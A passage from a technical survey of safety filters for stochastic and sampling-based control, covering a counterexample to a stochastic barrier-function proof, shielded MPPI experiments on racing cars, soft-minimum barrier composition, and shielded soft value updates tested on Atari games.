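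The counterexample is an uncontrolled particle that moves randomly on a line. The safe set is the positive half of the line, and h is the particle's position. The average change in h is zero, which is greater than −h wherever h is positive, so the condition holds throughout the safe set. The theorem therefore implies that the particle never crosses zero, but it does. If the noise has σ² = 0.01 square metres per second and the particle starts 10 centimetres from zero, it has a 32% chance of reaching zero within a second and about a 99% chance within an hour.

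The original proof splits time into intervals at the moments when h crosses a chosen level, and handles the intervals in order. Random motion can cross a level infinitely often in an arbitrarily short time, so the proof may not cover any time after the first crossing.

The corrected condition derived by So and colleagues does guarantee safety with probability one. Near the edge, it requires an average push away from the edge of about σ²/h, the same push that the optimal controller applied near a wall with infinite cost. They also show that a push proportional to 1/√h, though unlimited, grows too slowly and still leaves some chance of a violation. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) had also found that the inputs need to be unbounded at the edge, which no drone's motors can supply.

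The failed proof does not mean that the filtered drones crash often, because noise in the simulations acts on a drone's speed and heading. Its position therefore changes smoothly, and the condition has to fail for a while before the drone reaches an obstacle. The safety margin adds further room. But the method has not been shown to enforce an absolute constraint. Other work on barrier functions for noisy systems bounds the probability of a violation over a limited time, and could support a similar bound for this method.

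Even without noise, the guarantee requires the drone to start in a state that satisfies both barrier conditions, which Song and colleagues checked before each flight. It also requires the filter to have a solution at every moment, which becomes harder when the motors have limits or when several obstacles restrict the input at once.

### Filters after path integral control

Most later work on this combination uses model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which repeats the weighted sampling of path integral control at every step. The controller takes a weighted average of random input sequences, applies the first input of the averaged sequence and plans again. The weights have the same exponential form as a soft policy, but these controllers solve one task at a time and do not compose value functions.

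A penalty for collisions is often too weak here as well. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), a path integral controller with a heavy collision penalty but no filter violated safety in 82% of trials with a small racing car. The researchers deliberately left the cost untuned to make violations frequent, and the controller simulated only ten sequences per step, so this is not a typical failure rate. *Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* (2026) gives two reasons why sampling cannot ensure long-term safety. The controller may not sample any safe sequence, or it may average its samples into an unsafe input. Even with a barrier function added to the cost, the resulting input may violate the barrier condition, as *Safety-aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control with Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) notes.

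Yin, Dawson and colleagues (2023) therefore use two layers in *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral*. The first adds a penalty to each simulated sequence that violates the barrier condition. The second adjusts the first few inputs of the averaged sequence to reduce any remaining violation. They tested the method on a simulated racing car with random disturbances and a deliberately poor cost function, and compared it with four other controllers. All the path integral controllers simulated 10,000 sequences per step.

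| Controller | Crash rate | Collisions per lap | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary path integral control | 0.46 | 1.02 | 4.90 |
| The same, with every planned step carried out perfectly | 0.31 | 0.74 | 4.94 |
| Risk-aware path integral control | 0.15 | 0.38 | 5.13 |
| Stochastic predictive control that also plans the spread of outcomes | 0.08 | 0.14 | 4.72 |
| Barrier penalty and repair | 0.02 | 0.13 | 5.04 |

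The second row shows that removing the effect of the disturbances would prevent only about a third of the crashes. The barrier layers prevented almost all of them, and the car was slightly faster too.

Yin and colleagues also tested a real one-fifth-scale car on a track with bumps that its model did not include. With 10,000 sequences per step, the barrier layers raised its average speed from 4.30 to 4.78 metres per second. With only 20, they raised it from 2.60 to 4.61. Yin and colleagues observed no collisions. A cheap processor can handle 20 sequences, so the barrier layers saved computation in this case.

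Yin and colleagues introduce the shield as a guarantee of safety, but its repair step runs for a fixed number of iterations and may stop before it has removed the violation. They call this step "an effective heuristic". Their barrier function also measures only the car's distance from the centre of the track, so a car heading for the edge too fast to turn away still counts as safe. The measured crash rate of 2% is consistent with a method that reduces risk without enforcing a hard constraint.

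### Planning with the filter in view

A shield that acts only after planning can make a good plan bad. Suppose a robot can reach the post room in two steps by going up and down a ramp, or in four steps along a level corridor. It plans to take the ramp because that route is shorter. At the top, the shield blocks the step down, and the only other way on takes ten steps, so the robot takes eleven steps instead of the corridor's four.

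| Values the robot uses | Ramp route | Corridor | Ramp route chosen at τ = 1 | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed without the shield | −2 | −4 | 88% | 10.2 |
| Computed with the shield | −11 | −4 | 0.1% | 4.0 |

The robot is safe in both cases, but in the first it usually walks to a ramp it may not use. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2022) raise this objection to barrier filters in *Safety Embedded Stochastic Optimal Control of Networked Multi-Agent Systems via Barrier States*, and add that filters tend to react late and may have no solution. Instead of a filter, they add a variable to the state that grows without limit as a drone approaches an obstacle, and include it in the cost, so that a plan with a finite cost avoids obstacles. In eight simulated flights with each method, most of the paths planned with an ordinary collision penalty hit obstacles, and none of those planned with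 the added variable did. But this moves avoidance back into the value function, and with noise they establish safety only in a mean-square sense, which describes an average.

The other reply is to keep the filter and include it in the planning. *Guaranteed-Safe MPPI Through Composite Control Barrier Functions for Efficient Sampling* (Rabiee and Hoagg, 2024) puts the filter inside the simulated robot. The planner proposes random inputs and the filter corrects them before they are simulated, so the planner gives a poor score to any route the filter would obstruct. It also wastes no samples on unsafe paths. In the paper's test, a wheeled robot had nine constraints: six obstacles, an outer wall and two speed limits. With 1,000 sampled sequences of 20 steps, it reached all four goals without a violation. The safety proof assumes an exact model, no noise and no limits on the input, and four successful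 runs are little evidence of how well the method works outside those conditions.

Rabiee and Hoagg merge their nine barrier functions into one with a soft minimum:

h = −(1/ρ) · ln Σ exp(−ρ · hⱼ)

Todorov's rule for mixing final costs has the same form, and its result is close to the smallest input. When the rule mixes costs, a task that ignores the pit can therefore cancel another task's penalty, but when it mixes safety margins, the result depends mostly on the most urgent hazard, which has the smallest margin.

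The soft minimum is always lower than the true one, which can make a safe gap look closed. Coker and Cui (2026), in *Exact-Safe MPPI*, calculate that if k barriers have the same smallest value, the difference is at least (ln k)/ρ. In their example, a robot must pass between two obstacles with ρ = 1.5. The margin in the passage is at most 0.396, but the soft minimum subtracts 0.462, so the planner finds no way through, however many sequences it samples. A larger ρ reduces the difference. Coker and Cui instead use the exact minimum and make the filter satisfy every barrier whose value is close to that minimum. The planner can then use the gap, but the filter only has a solution if one input can satisfy all those barriers at once. A robot between two hazards can therefore again be left without an allowed action.

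Composed value functions can account for a shield in the same way if every component is trained with the shield active. The shielded task is an ordinary decision process with fewer actions, so the exact mixture rule still applies under its usual conditions, which are that actions have deterministic effects and tasks differ only in their final rewards. If a new hazard appears, the engineer recomputes the shield and can immediately reuse the old components. The robot remains safe, but until someone retrains the components, they may lead it to ramps it cannot use.

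### A shield inside the soft value update

*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a soft policy behind a shield, using both stored data and new experience. A function g(s, a) returns 1 if action a is allowed in state s and 0 if not. When the policy proposes a forbidden action, the program carries out the nearest allowed one. When it updates the values, it removes forbidden actions from the policy's next choice and rescales the probabilities of the others, as with a shielded reference. The values therefore never include rewards from actions the shield would block.

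The value update doesn't quite match how the robot chooses actions. Suppose a policy takes three actions with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and g forbids the first. The value update rescales the other two probabilities to 60% and 40%. But the robot replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one, so if that is the second action, it takes the two allowed actions 80% and 20% of the time. The proof that the values converge covers a simpler update, which always uses the best allowed action and has no entropy bonus.

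The method scored higher on average across 26 Atari games than the ten or so methods it was compared with. But it also changes how the program samples its data, so the ablation results are more informative about the shield.

| Game | Full method | Shield only at run time | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Amidar* | 286 | 193 | 172 |
| *Breakout* | 562 | 416 | 434 |
| *Crazy Climber* | 124,632 | 108,962 | 102,264 |
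| *Freeway* | 36 | 27 | 24 |
| *James Bond* | 1,276 | 932 | 862 |
| *Q\*bert* | 17,464 | 13,478 | 13,867 |

Including the shield in the value update improved the score in all six games. Using it only at run time gave slightly higher scores than no shield in four games and slightly lower scores in the other two. In a separate experiment, an agent with a run-time shield and ordinary value updates learned well at first, but its score collapsed midway through training. It still went about as long before its first violation as an agent using the full method, so a shield can keep an agent safe even when the agent's values become useless for the task.

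These results depend on g, which Cai and colleagues take as given. They also assume that every state has at least one allowed action. A function that checks only the next step would break this assumption for the letter robot, because it would forbid every action on the lower ramp. For the robot to have an allowed action in every state it can reach, g must already block the shortcut, which requires working out beforehand which states are viable. The function could come from the removal algorithm or from a shield based on a learned model, and it would have the guarantees and weaknesses of its source.

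The tests suggest that the function g did not rule out every route to a violation. In *Seaquest*, the full method had a median time to first violation of 9,634 steps, more than twice that of the best alternative. A complete g would have prevented all violations, so this figure implies that some occurred, unless it only reflects how long the episodes lasted.
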